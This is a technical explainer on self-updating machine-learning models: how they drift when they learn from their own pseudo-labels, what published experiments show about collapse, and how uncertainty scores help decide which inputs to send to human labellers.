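# When a self-updating model should ask people for labels

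## How a self-updating model works and where its labels come from

A self-updating model is a machine-learning model whose parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, keep changing while people use it. The more common practice is to train a model on a fixed set of examples, freeze it, and replace it when it becomes outdated. Self-updating models suit settings where the data keeps changing. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) studied maintenance models at Bosch that had to handle 25 product configurations over five years, in factories whose machines generate too much data to store it all and retrain repeatedly. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, uses people's interactions with its coding model to train it and produces a new version every five hours.

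A self-updating model needs some indication of which of its outputs were right. The best indication is ground truth, the correct answer for an input as given by an expert or a reliable check. An answer attached to an input is called a label, and labels from people can take a long time to produce. Settles (2010) reported in *Active Learning Literature Survey* that labelling one minute of speech takes about ten minutes word by word and nearly seven hours sound by sound.

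Suppose a classifier sorts 10,000 incident reports a day into categories such as equipment fault, staff error and outside cause. Experts can label 100 of them a day, and the organisation can tolerate an error rate of 10%. At that rate, the classifier puts 1,000 reports a day in the wrong category. The experts could correct at most 100 of these, even if every report they checked was misclassified. If the model also learns from the other 9,900 reports, it has to do so without expert labels.

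### Once round the loop

The reports reach the model as a stream, a sequence of inputs that arrive over time, singly or in batches. The classifier outputs a probability for every category and assigns each report to the most probable one. It makes this prediction before it receives any label for that report. In the protocol of *Training-Free Active Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language Models* (2026), for instance, a label can improve only later predictions.

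The system may next make a query, which is a request for a human label on a particular input. A trigger is a rule that turns a measured signal into a query, usually by comparing the signal with a threshold. For example, a trigger could query every report whose top probability falls below 0.6. Cacciarelli and Kulahci (2023), in *Active learning for data streams*, distinguish single-pass systems, which decide on each input as it appears, from window-based systems, which collect a chunk of the stream and pick the most informative inputs from it. Both are limited by a label budget, which is the number of queries, or the fraction of inputs queried, that the operator has the resources for, such as 100 reports a day or 1% of reports.

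A report may then receive an expert's label, a weaker substitute, or nothing. Weak supervision means training on signals that are cheaper and less reliable than expert labels, such as another model's judgments or user clicks. Cursor trains a model that suggests code as a programmer types. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours, which is too fast for a panel of experts to label the data. A programmer's decision to accept a suggestion can serve as a weak label, but it doesn't show that the code is correct.

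Expert answers also arrive late. Researchers on data streams commonly assume that a label arrives as soon as the system requests it, which Cacciarelli and Kulahci call unrealistic for many applications. If the experts return their labels the next morning, the model will have sorted thousands more reports by then, and it may have used part of its labeling budget on near-copies of a report already waiting for an answer.

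The last step is the update, which changes the parameters, and the loop begins again with the next input.

### Shift in the world, drift in the model

Distribution shift is a change, after training, in the inputs or in how they relate to the correct answers. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) describes a data stream as pairs of an input X and a label y, each drawn at time t from a distribution p_t(X, y). A shift occurs when that distribution changes, either suddenly or gradually.

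Software can detect a change in p(X), the distribution of inputs, from the text alone. For example, if the organisation buys a new kind of machine, the reports will contain new words. Detecting a change in p(y|X), the probability of each answer given the input, typically requires labels. If a regulator decides that a certain mishap now counts as an equipment fault instead of a staff error, the correct answers change but the reports read exactly as before. Late labels also delay detection. In the experiments of *What Changed?* (2026), a detector that took 1,300 inputs to find such a change took 2,300 when labels came 1,000 inputs late, and 3,300 when they came 2,000 late. Late labels had no effect on detecting changes in the inputs.

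Model drift is the gradual departure of an updating model from correct behaviour, caused by its own updates. It is different from distribution shift, which much of the literature confusingly calls "concept drift". Shift can affect even a frozen model, but only a model that updates can drift, and it can do so even when the world hasn't changed. The two may look alike on a chart of the error rate, but shift is a reason to adapt faster, while drift is a reason to slow down or go back to an earlier version.

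### Two ways to update without labels

Test-time adaptation means updating a trained model on the unlabelled inputs it receives in use. Active test-time adaptation also asks people to label a few of those inputs. Without labels, the update has to be based on the model's own predictions. The survey *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) describes two widely used ways of doing this, entropy minimisation and pseudo-labelling.

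Entropy measures how evenly a prediction spreads its probability over the possible answers. For C classes with probabilities p₁ to p_C, it is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p_C ln p_C)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability, and highest when every class has the same share. With three classes that maximum is ln 3, about 1.10. Say the classifier gives a report 0.70 for equipment fault, 0.20 for staff error and 0.10 for outside cause. The three terms come to 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23, for an entropy of 0.80. A more confident prediction of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 has an entropy of 0.39.

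Entropy minimisation adjusts the parameters so that H falls. The reasoning, as Huzaifa, Schönherr and Eisenhofer (2026), in *WISE-ATTA*, put it, is that many shifts lower a model's confidence without changing which class comes out on top, so sharpening the prediction undoes the harm. The standard method is Tent, which Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, introduced for image classifiers. For each batch it does the following:

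1. It re-estimates the averages and spreads that the network uses to standardise its internal signals, and makes its predictions.
2. It computes the entropy of those predictions.
3. It changes a small set of scaling and shifting parameters, under 1% of the total, in the direction that lowers the entropy. The change takes effect from the next batch.

A model can trivially lower the entropy of a single prediction by giving all the probability to the class that already leads. To prevent this, Tent optimizes predictions for a whole batch together, using parameters shared across the batch. On ImageNet-C, a benchmark of artificially corrupted photographs, Tent had 44.0% error, compared with 49.9% for the re-estimation step alone. But on a harder shift, from handwritten digits to photographed house numbers, it raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%.

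A pseudo-label is the model's own prediction used as if it were the correct label. *Pseudo-Label* (Lee, 2013) gave the procedure its simple form, in which the model trains on the class with the highest predicted probability and recomputes that class at every update. Many versions skip predictions below a confidence threshold. With 600 labelled handwritten digits and a large unlabelled remainder, Lee's pseudo-labels cut the error from 8.57% to 5.03%. But the 600 true labels stayed in the training mix throughout, and Lee slowly raised the weight of the pseudo-labels from zero. A model adapting on a stream of data may have no true labels to keep it from drifting.

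Lee also argued that pseudo-labelling is in effect a form of entropy minimisation, and the three-class example supports this. The table shows the result of one training step of size 1, applied directly to the raw scores behind the probabilities. In the last row, an expert has read the report and labelled it a staff error.

| | Equipment fault | Staff error | Outside cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
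| After entropy minimisation | 0.789 | 0.140 | 0.071 |
| After a pseudo-label | 0.788 | 0.137 | 0.075 |
| After the expert's label | 0.394 | 0.504 | 0.102 |

The two label-free updates are almost indistinguishable. Both strengthen the leading answer, which helps if that answer is right. Here it is wrong, and they push the correct one from 0.20 down to 0.14, while a single expert label puts it in the lead. (A real update moves parameters that all reports share, so the effect on any one report is smaller and spills over onto others.)

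Active methods commonly add the two kinds of signal together. Huzaifa and colleagues minimise a weighted sum of the batch's entropy and a supervised loss. The supervised loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the expert's answer. For the report above, it is −ln 0.20, or 1.61. In a batch without a query, the supervised loss is zero and only the entropy term affects the update.

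### Stability and plasticity

Stability is a model's ability to keep its existing performance through updates, and plasticity is its ability to learn new things. *The stability-plasticity dilemma* (Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin, 2013) describes the two as ends of one continuum. Extreme plasticity leads to catastrophic forgetting, in which new material wipes out old, and extreme stability leads to entrenchment, in which early learning blocks later learning. The Bosch models were at risk of forgetting because old product configurations stayed in operation while new ones came in. Feuerriegel found that methods designed to limit forgetting lowered cost-related indicators by more than 40% relative to the alternatives. Loss of plasticity takes longer to show. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained small language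 models on eight languages in rotation and tested after each full cycle how quickly a copy could learn Vietnamese. Every model eventually got worse at it. Larger size delayed the decline, which began after the first cycle for models of 5 and 12 million parameters and after the seventh for one of 83 million. Lowering the learning rate to protect old skills therefore sacrifices some ability to learn new ones, but keeping it high doesn't guarantee that the model will stay quick to learn.

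### Three decisions in one request

It is easy to speak of "asking for a label" as a single choice. It involves at least three.

A self-updating model has to decide when to ask experts for a label and which input to ask about. Huzaifa and colleagues point out that earlier active methods for test-time adaptation focused on choosing the input and assumed a label in every batch, so they did not address timing. Their method uses a different signal for each decision. It asks for a label when an unusually large share of a batch's predictions are confident, then picks the input whose prediction has been changing the most. A system that merges the two decisions could not follow this rule, whether or not it is the best one.

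The obvious use for an expert's label is to train the model. *Training-Free Active Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language Models* describes an alternative in which the model stays frozen and the labels go into a memory, which then helps to correct predictions on similar inputs. A label can also serve as a spot check, which is an expert label obtained to measure the model's error rate, whether or not the model also trains on it. Labels chosen for training can be unsuitable for measuring the error rate. If the experts label the 100 most doubtful of the day's 10,000 reports and find that the model got 40 wrong, those labels are useful for training, but they don't show the error rate over all 10,000 because the most doubtful reports aren't representative of the rest.

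Researchers took up these decisions one at a time. Atlas, Cohn and Ladner (1989), in *Training Connectionist Networks with Queries and Selective Sampling*, proposed training a neural network on examples from the regions it had not yet learned, and Cohn, Atlas and Ladner (1994) developed the idea fully in *Improving Generalization with Active Learning*. They assumed that collecting inputs takes little effort and labelling them takes a lot, so a learner should look at many inputs and request labels only for those that earlier examples don't settle. This can save many labels. Finding a boundary on a line to within a thousandth of the line's length takes about ten well-chosen queries, or on the order of a thousand random ones. According to Settles, much of the work that followed chose queries from a fixed pool of unlabelled data. In 2004 Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proposed a simple rule for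 streams, which is to query at random, with a higher probability the closer an input lies to the classifier's boundary. Zliobaite, Bifet and colleagues (2011) then dealt with streams that change, in *Active Learning with Evolving Streaming Data*. Their later paper, *Active learning with drifting streaming data*, explained that queries concentrated near the boundary can miss a change far from it. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Online Continual Adaptation with Active Self-Training*, combined queries with learning from the model's own predictions, and by 2026 Huzaifa and colleagues were treating the timing of labels as a separate problem.

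### What each choice costs

The most visible burden on the operator is human time, at 100 expert readings a day. The errors the model makes before it is corrected are less visible. If a shift raises the error rate from 10% to 15%, the model gets another 500 reports a day wrong, or 2,000 over a four-day delay in responding. Updates can also do damage. A mistaken prediction affects one report, but a bad update can spoil predictions on all the reports that follow.

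Reducing one of these tends to increase another. With fewer queries, the updates depend more on pseudo-labels. Cautious updates do less damage, but errors last longer after a shift. Frequent updates on unlabelled reports take no expert time and respond within the hour, but each one starts from predictions that the previous update has altered.

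## What happens when a model keeps learning from its own predictions

When an update without labels strengthens a wrong answer, the model becomes more likely to make the same mistake on the next similar input. If it does, the following update trains on that mistake too.

### How one wrong pseudo-label leads to the next

Suppose the organisation that sorts incident reports buys a new machine, and reports about it often mention a "coupling alarm". The alarms happen because operators are skipping a step, so the correct category is staff error, but the classifier initially gives equipment fault a probability of 0.55. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that these are the only two categories and that the probability of equipment fault is 1/(1 + e^(−w)), where w is a single weight attached to the phrase "coupling alarm".

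1. The classifier files the first report under equipment fault and adopts that answer as its pseudo-label.
2. The update raises w by half the gap between the probability and 1. The probability attached to the phrase is now 0.605.
3. The second report gets the same wrong pseudo-label, with more confidence, and pushes the probability to 0.65.
4. After the tenth report, the probability is 0.83.

None of the ten reports contained any evidence for equipment fault. The classifier has become more confident without becoming more accurate (a loss of calibration), and its higher confidence also keeps it from asking for labels. A rule that queries reports with a top probability below 0.6 would select the first report, but if no expert is free at that moment, the rule skips the other nine because their top probabilities are too high.

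An expert's label on the first report would have lowered the probability to 0.48, and the next pseudo-label would have been right. After ten wrong updates, it takes five expert labels in a row to bring the probability below 0.5.

### A toy model of the loop

A toy model with invented constants shows how such errors add up. Let e be the share of predictions that are wrong. After each update,

new e = e₀ + g × previous e

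Here e₀ is the error that would remain if every label in the update were right, and g is how many points of new error each point of pseudo-label error causes. The value of g is well below 1 when mistakes are scattered, because correct examples outweigh them, and higher when the model makes the same mistake on a whole group of inputs.

With e₀ = 4% and g = 0.8, the error rises from 4% to 7.2%, then 9.8%, and eventually settles at e₀/(1 − g) = 20%, where further updates leave it unchanged. If experts replace a random quarter of the pseudo-labels with true ones, only three quarters of the old error carries over, so g drops to 0.6 and the error settles at 10%.

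| Updates | g = 0.8 | g = 0.6 | g = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 1 | 7.2% | 6.4% | 8.0% |
| 5 | 14.8% | 9.5% | 24.0% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 10.0% | 44.0% |
| Eventually | 20% | 10% | 100% |

At g = 1, each update keeps all the old error and adds another 4 points, so the error grows until every prediction is wrong after 24 updates. When g is just below 1, the error settles, but small changes in g greatly change the level at which it does. At g = 0.95, it settles at 80%.

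In the running example, the experts' 100 labels a day cover only 1% of the reports. If they replaced pseudo-labels at random, g would fall from 0.8 to 0.792 and the final error from 20% to 19.2%. With so few labels, asking experts is worthwhile only if each label has more effect than replacing a random pseudo-label would, either because the model is wrong on that input or because the update gives the label more weight.

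The toy model keeps g constant, although a model that is getting worse may also make more systematic mistakes. It also leaves out the fact that self-training sometimes removes errors.

### Image classifiers with and without a reset

ImageNet-C, the benchmark of corrupted photographs, has 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression. Huzaifa and colleagues compare four label-free methods on it at the highest severity, using ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. They test the methods both with the original parameters restored whenever the corruption changes and with the model carrying its updates through all 15. Wang and Ding (2025), in *Effortless Active Labeling for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, give the same averages to the decimal, so the two papers count as one measurement. Wang and Ding also report the network's error without adaptation.

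| Method | Error with a reset at each new corruption | Error with no reset | Share of the benefit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 82.0% | 82.0% | – |
| Tent | 56.9% | 70.9% | 56% |
| CoTTA | 61.5% | 69.8% | 40% |
| SAR | 56.2% | 60.7% | 17% |
| ETA | 52.0% | 56.9% | 16% |

The last column shows the rise in error as a share of the method's earlier gain over the unadapted network. Tent, the plain entropy minimiser, loses more than half of its gain. ETA, which skips predictions it rates as unreliable, loses the least. SAR has a safeguard that restores the original parameters when predictions become extremely confident, so its "no reset" figure excludes only resets by the experimenters.

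Without resets, all four methods still beat the unadapted network on average, so an operator who looked only at the average would leave them running. But on some corruptions, Tent does worse than no adaptation. On brightened images, the unadapted network has an error of 41.1%. Tent lowers this to 32.7% if the network is reset first, but raises it to 56.0% if the network keeps the updates from the ten earlier corruptions. On JPEG compression, the last corruption in the sequence, Tent without resets has an error of 74.9%, compared with 68.4% for the unadapted network.

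Carrying updates over can help too. On the second of the three kinds of noise that open the sequence, Tent has a lower error rate without a reset (63.9%) than with one (69.0%), presumably because some of what it learned from the first kind was still useful. A reset discards these useful updates along with the errors. It also requires knowing when the corruption changes, and a model in use doesn't get that information.

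These comparisons show that damage builds up, but they don't isolate the loop as the cause. Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, come closer by cutting it. Many methods keep two copies of the model: a student, which trains, and a teacher, which supplies the pseudo-labels. After each update,

new teacher = β × old teacher + (1 − β) × student

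with β commonly set to 0.999. The averaging is meant to smooth out the student's mistakes. Sójka and colleagues split each of the student's steps into the move that true labels would have produced and the noise that wrong pseudo-labels add. The teacher absorbs both. The original model's share in the teacher is βⁿ after n updates, which at β = 0.999 comes to 37% after 1,000 updates and less than 1% after 5,000. By then the teacher consists almost entirely of past students, and as it gets worse it adds more noise to the student's next step.

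Sójka and colleagues then froze the teacher (β = 1) and ran the ImageNet-C sequence 20 times. The unadapted model gets 18.0% of the images right. With CoTTA's training objective alone, a student with an averaged teacher reached 27.3% on a single pass but averaged only 7.9% over the 20. With a frozen teacher, it averaged 31.3%. The two runs differed only in whether the student's errors could get back into the pseudo-labels, so this is good evidence that the feedback causes the decline. A short test can easily miss the decline, because it began only after the second pass. In a test of the full CoTTA method, a teacher that updated very slowly (β = 0.9999) beat the frozen one over 20 passes but fell far below it over 100.

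Long streams can end in model collapse, in which a classifier predicts the same few classes whatever the input. Such a model still scores well on its own training objective, since constant, confident answers have almost no entropy and always match their own pseudo-labels. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) tested ten methods on streams in which one corruption gradually fades into the next. In the hardest version, the unadapted model was right 1.27% of the time, and six of the ten methods did worse. One of the six was ETA, the best performer in the table above, at 0.32%. When Lim and colleagues tracked ten classes over a stream in which all classes were equally common, ETA eventually stopped predicting any of the ten. Restoring its original parameters at regular intervals raised its accuracy to 9.77%. The same update rule can help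 or ruin a model, depending on how many of the pseudo-labels are right to begin with. In the easiest version, ETA raised accuracy from 33.9% to 43.2% without resets.

That may also explain why *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) found no collapse when it ran Tent and two other methods without resets on CIFAR-10-C, a benchmark of small corrupted images in ten classes. Tent's accuracy on images with Gaussian noise was 74.4% when they first appeared and 76.4% when they returned 160 batches later. But the stream had only 256 batches, compared with nearly 12,000 for a full pass through ImageNet-C, and roughly three quarters or more of the pseudo-labels on those images were correct. A model with pseudo-labels that accurate may be safe for a long time, but 256 batches are too few to show how long.

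### Majority votes in language models

A language model can produce a pseudo-label by voting. It writes several solutions to a maths problem, and the most common final answer becomes the label. Reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes rewarded outputs more likely, then rewards every solution that reached this answer.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, trained three models from the Qwen3 family on maths in three ways: with true answers, with majority votes, and with majority votes after removing the wrong ones. With all the votes, performance improved at first and then deteriorated rapidly. Without the wrong votes, it stayed stable. The accuracy of the votes had been declining steadily before the sharp drop, as the loop would predict. Removing the wrong votes isn't a practical remedy, because it takes the true answers to know which they are, but it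 does identify the cause. (CARE, the method that Wang and colleagues go on to propose, buys true answers for a selected fifth of the problems.)

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, found the same rise and fall when they trained a small Qwen3 model on about 17,000 problems. Early on, majority votes worked at least as well as true answers. Later, the reward kept rising while scores on test problems fell, so anyone monitoring only the reward would have missed the decline.

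They also worked out what the reward does to a single problem. Let p be the probability that the model gives the majority answer. If the training fully optimises the reward before the next vote,

new p = kp / (kp + 1 − p)

where k is greater than 1, and larger the more freely the training lets the model move. In other words, the odds of the majority answer are multiplied by k. With k = 2, an answer that starts at 0.40 goes to 0.57, 0.73, 0.84 and 0.91. A real update covers only part of that distance, but He and colleagues prove that p still tends to 1, provided that the majority answer never changes and every update makes it more likely. Whether the answer is correct doesn't enter into the formula.

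The proof shows how errors get locked in, but not why the votes become less accurate. If no majority answer changed, the accuracy of the votes would stay constant, so some votes that start out right must turn wrong. This probably happens because training on one problem changes parameters that other problems share. In a related experiment, He and colleagues trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, rewarding confidence instead of agreement. In 22 cases, the training only raised the model's confidence in its initial top answer.

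The number of different problems strongly affects whether majority-vote training collapses. With 128 problems or fewer, it didn't collapse within 600 updates, while with 512 or more it did. He et al. also picked 32 problems on which nearly all the majority votes were wrong, and training on them still improved scores on other problems. They suggest that a small set lets the model memorise a few answers, whereas a large one forces changes throughout the model. Wrong votes alone are therefore not enough to cause a collapse. It also seems to require a variety of problems, and a self-updating model on a stream gets plenty because new inputs keep arriving.

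He et al. tuned five label-free rewards, and even their most stable settings failed after about 1,000 updates. A reward based on the probability of the whole answer led to overly short answers, and rewards based on entropy led to repetitive ones. They conclude that such training always collapses eventually, which is more than their evidence shows. In their comparison of starting models, Llama-3.1-8B failed by update 40, but the reward of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a model with more prior training, still agreed with the truth more than 80% of the time when the run ended.

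### Why self-training can help

Theory offers a reason for the early gains in these experiments. *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (Wu, Yang and Sun, 2026) analyses linear regression, in which the prediction is a weighted sum of the input's features. It considers the case where there are more features than training examples. The first model learns from true labels with random noise in them, and each later model learns from fresh inputs that the previous model has labelled.

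A later model can learn only the patterns that its own limited set of inputs reveals, so every round loses some information. Noise from the original labels is spread over all directions in the data, and each round removes much of it. A real signal along a direction in which the inputs vary strongly shows up in nearly every set of inputs, so it fades slowly. Wu and colleagues call the loss of noise "denoising" and the loss of signal "signal forgetting". The prediction error is the sum of a noise part, which shrinks each round, and a forgetting part, which grows.

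Their formulas illustrate the trade-off in a case with twice as many features as examples, a signal of size 1, inputs that vary 25 times as much along the signal as in other directions, and label noise with a variance of 4. In each round, the error from noise roughly halves, while the model keeps 25/26 of the signal. The total squared error falls from 4.07 to 1.09 after three rounds of self-training. After ten rounds it is back up to 3.11, nearly all of it due to forgetting. A model that had forgotten everything would have an error of 25.

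So the best policy in this setting is to self-train for a few rounds and then stop, and Wu and colleagues give a way to estimate the stopping point from the data. A model that updates for as long as it is in use has no stopping point. The analysis also assumes that noise enters only at the start, that each round's inputs are independent of the others, and that the true relation between inputs and answers stays fixed. If a regulator redefines "equipment fault", a model that learned the old definition will make systematic errors rather than random ones, and self-training will preserve them.

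How a model trains on its pseudo-labels also affects the result. In *Efficient Learning for Product Attributes with Compact Multimodal Models*, Kulkarni (2025) had a small model that reads images and text answer questions about products in an online shop, such as the pattern on a suitcase. The model answered each question seven times, and the most frequent answer became the pseudo-label. Retraining on answers that matched the pseudo-label raised accuracy from 75.1% to 78.5% with 1,000 unlabelled products, but reduced it to 66.5% with 5,000. Kulkarni then used the same votes to pair each majority answer with a minority answer, and trained the model to prefer the majority answer. This raised accuracy to 85.7%, and accuracy kept improving with more unlabelled products.

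Pairs can come only from questions the model answered in different ways, so training leaves out questions it always answered the same way. The preference method also measures every change against a fixed copy of the starting model. Either feature could weaken the loop, but Kulkarni's experiment doesn't separate their effects. The experiment also used a fixed collection of products, so it doesn't show that the gain would last on a stream.

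### How much human data prevents collapse

Most theory on this question concerns generative models, which produce text or images and may later train on their own output. For them, model collapse means gradually losing touch with the real distribution of the data. Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, describe a model that retrains on a growing collection of examples. For every synthetic example that the model contributes, people contribute μ new ones. If θ is the list of probabilities that the model gives to the possible outcomes, then over many rounds it follows

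dθ/dt = [S(θ) − θ] + μ[θ_H − θ] + ε

The human distribution is θ_H, ε is training error, and S(θ) is the distribution the model samples from. S(θ) differs from θ because of the temperature setting, T, which exaggerates the differences between the model's probabilities when T is below 1. The first bracket pulls the model towards its own exaggerated output, and the second pulls it back towards the human data.

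A case with two outcomes can be solved by hand. Suppose that people choose each outcome half the time, that T is 0.5, and that there is no training error. Without human data, any imbalance grows until the model always produces the same outcome. One human example for every two synthetic ones prevents this collapse, but the model still settles at 79% for one outcome and 21% for the other. It returns to an even split only if there are at least as many human examples as synthetic ones.

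Marchi and colleagues prove that, in the general case, the model stays close to an equilibrium between the two pulls if μ is above a threshold. This threshold depends mostly on the probability of the rarest outcome, and halving that probability roughly quadruples the human data required. They also find that μ has to grow much faster with the number of outcomes, n, than earlier work implied. They suggest a μ that grows slightly faster than n^2.5 to keep the error shrinking in proportion to 1/n. Taken literally, this means a model with 1,000 outcomes would need more than 30 million human examples for each synthetic one.

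Nobody could supply that many human examples, but the threshold is only a sufficient amount, and the true minimum can be far lower. With two outcomes, the threshold is more than 16 human examples per synthetic one, when one is enough. The proof also assumes that the human distribution never changes and gives every outcome some probability, that training error is bounded, and that an equilibrium exists. Distribution shift breaks the first assumption, so the result doesn't provide a label budget for a classifier on a changing stream. It is more useful for showing that rare categories are the hardest to protect.

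The source of the data matters as well as the amount. In *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, Wu, Zhou and Su (2026) studied groups of models that train on one another's output. They proved, for linear regression and a broad class of other statistical models, that errors stay under control when every model learns from a stable source, either directly or through other models. A model without such a source can make others collapse too. In one example, a model learns from both a stable source and a second model that trains only on itself, and both models collapse. A frozen model counts as a stable source in this theory, which fits the success of the frozen teacher on ImageNet-C. But the theory assumes that the frozen model started from data like those the other models are trying to learn. After a shift, its answers may be wrong even though they are stable.

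## Measuring uncertainty to decide which inputs need a human label

An expert's label helps most on a report the classifier would otherwise get wrong. Nobody knows in advance which reports those are, so most query rules use the classifier's uncertainty as a stand-in. Researchers measure uncertainty in several ways, and the choice affects which reports the experts see.

### Four scores

Top-class confidence is the highest probability in a prediction, max(p₁, …, p_C). The lower it is, the stronger the reason to ask for a label. The margin is the highest probability minus the second highest, so a small margin means that the top two classes are almost equally likely. Cacciarelli and Kulahci note that the margin is a good indicator when there are many classes, presumably because it ignores the unlikely ones. Entropy includes the unlikely classes too, and a high value is a reason to ask.

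The fourth score needs a group of models, often called a committee or ensemble. If M models give a class the probabilities q₁ to q_M, with an average of q̄, the variance is

V = [(q₁ − q̄)² + … + (q_M − q̄)²] / M

High variance means that the models' predictions differ. On a stream, the models can be trained on data from different periods. Cacciarelli and Kulahci describe a 2007 method that trains one model on each chunk of the stream and requests labels for the inputs on which the most recent models' predictions vary most.

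Suppose three versions of the incident classifier each classify two reports. The probabilities are for equipment fault, staff error and outside cause, in that order. The first three scores are calculated from the average prediction.

| | Report A | Report B | Report to query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.50, 0.45, 0.05 | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | |
| Model 2 | 0.52, 0.43, 0.05 | 0.65, 0.10, 0.25 | |
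| Model 3 | 0.48, 0.47, 0.05 | 0.10, 0.60, 0.30 | |
| Average | 0.50, 0.45, 0.05 | 0.55, 0.25, 0.20 | |
| Top-class confidence | 0.50 | 0.55 | A |
| Margin | 0.05 | 0.30 | A |
| Entropy | 0.86 | 1.00 | B |
| Variance for equipment fault | 0.0003 | 0.11 | B |

Confidence and margin rank report A as more uncertain because two categories are nearly tied, while entropy and variance rank B as more uncertain because all three are still possible. With only two categories, confidence, margin and entropy would always rank reports in the same order, because each would depend only on the top probability.

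### Doubt that a label can remove

Report A might describe an operator who skipped a check on a machine with a worn belt. All three models give substantial probability to both equipment fault and staff error, and experts might well be divided too. A label would settle this report but do little to help the models classify similar ones. The models disagree about report B, which suggests that they trained on too few reports like it, and more labels would probably make them agree. Uncertainty that comes from the data itself is usually called aleatoric, while uncertainty that comes from gaps in what the model has learned is called epistemic.

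Entropy mixes the two, as *OFAL* (2025) points out. A committee can separate them with a quantity called mutual information:

I = entropy of the average prediction − average of the models' own entropies

For report A this is 0.856 − 0.855, or about 0.001. For report B it is 0.997 − 0.716, or 0.28. So nearly all the doubt about A is ambiguity, while more than a quarter of the doubt about B comes from disagreement that labels could resolve.

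*Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) measured the benefit of this distinction on ImageNet-64, a collection of small photographs, in a setting where the exact epistemic uncertainty of each image was known rather than estimated. Querying the images with the most epistemic uncertainty raised accuracy 1.6 times as much as querying those with the highest entropy. It also took 47.8% fewer queries to reach the same mid-range accuracy.

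A deployed system can only estimate epistemic uncertainty, and with estimates its advantage over total uncertainty can disappear. In the active-learning tests of *probly* (2026), total uncertainty consistently beat the epistemic part alone. The best performers were calibration methods, which can't measure epistemic uncertainty. The proposed explanation is that ambiguity is high near the boundary between classes, where a label helps locate the boundary. Poor estimates of the epistemic part may also have contributed. The measure of disagreement matters too. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) compared several epistemic scores using Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network repeatedly with random parts switched off and treats the runs as a committee. Active learning benefited most from a score based on disagreement over the predicted label. On this evidence, an operator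 with a small budget has no strong reason to replace entropy with mutual information without testing both.

Whether a label can reduce uncertainty also depends on where the labelled input comes from. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) gives an example that can be adapted to incident reports. Suppose all the labelled reports come from one plant, where each report's category is as random as a coin toss. At a second plant, every report belongs to the same category, but nobody knows which. A single label from the second plant would reveal that category, but even a million more from the first would not. A query rule that never selects reports from the second plant therefore cannot remove that uncertainty, however large its labelling budget.

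*JUCAL* (2026) suggests comparing epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty over a whole dataset before paying for anything. More labels are the better investment when epistemic uncertainty is larger, but when aleatoric uncertainty (ambiguity) is larger, it is better to measure more about each input. For the incident reports, that could mean adding the date of the machine's last service to the form.

### Why the most uncertain input can be a poor choice

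Classical active learning can train on each label many times. A model adapting on a stream often takes one small step and moves on, so the label has to be useful in that step. In *Effortless Active Labeling for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, Wang and Ding argue that high-entropy inputs are too hard to learn from in one step, while low-entropy inputs add little to what the model already knows. They prefer inputs on the border between the original training data and the new data. In a toy example with two labelled points per class, training on points close to the original data gave 93.1% accuracy, compared with 87.1% for points further away.

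They also tested the standard scores on image classifiers. The network labelled one image in each batch of 64, and only the rule for choosing that image varied. On ImageNet-C without resets, the errors were 61.6% for highest entropy, 60.8% for lowest confidence and 59.8% for smallest margin, compared with 54.7% for a random choice. Huzaifa and colleagues, who found highest entropy the weakest of three rules on another benchmark, also attribute this to inputs too ambiguous for a single update.

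However, all three standard scores beat random choice in Wang and Ding's experiment on ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renditions. Choosing the images with the smallest margin gave an error of 51.8%, compared with 53.5% for random choice. ImageNet-C is harsher. The unadapted network starts with a 97.8% error on the first corruption, so the most uncertain images may be close to unreadable.

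### EATTA

Wang and Ding's own method, EATTA, looks for border inputs by testing how easily a prediction changes. For each batch it does the following:

1. It predicts a class for every image and adopts that class as the pseudo-label.
2. It adds a little random noise to the image's features, the internal numbers from which the last part of the network computes its prediction, and recomputes the probability of the same class.
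3. It queries the image whose probability changed most. To spread labels over the classes, it gives priority to images whose pseudo-labels don't match any of the most recently labelled classes.
4. It updates the network on the expert's label and on the confident predictions for the other images.

The score in the third step is

change = |p(features) − p(features + noise)|

where p is the probability of the pseudo-label. Suppose the noise moves one image from 0.62 to 0.41, another from 0.30 to 0.27 and a third from 0.97 to 0.96. EATTA queries the first, with a change of 0.21, although the second has much lower confidence.

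The fourth step has a problem of scale. The expert's label often contradicts the prediction, which produces a large gradient, meaning a strong push on the parameters. The entropy loss applies only to predictions that are already confident, so its gradient is small. Simply adding the two would let one labelled image dominate the update. If G_s is the size of the gradient from the expert's label and G_u the size of the one from the entropy loss, EATTA sets

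weight on the expert's label = 2G_u / (G_s + G_u)

weight on the entropy loss = 2G_s / (G_s + G_u)

With G_s = 9 and G_u = 1, the weights are 0.2 and 1.8, so each loss has a strength of 1.8 after weighting. EATTA also averages the weights with those of earlier batches to prevent sudden jumps.

The next table gives the errors that Wang and Ding report on ImageNet-C without resets. SimATTA and HILTTA are earlier active methods, and SimATTA keeps a memory of 300 labelled images.

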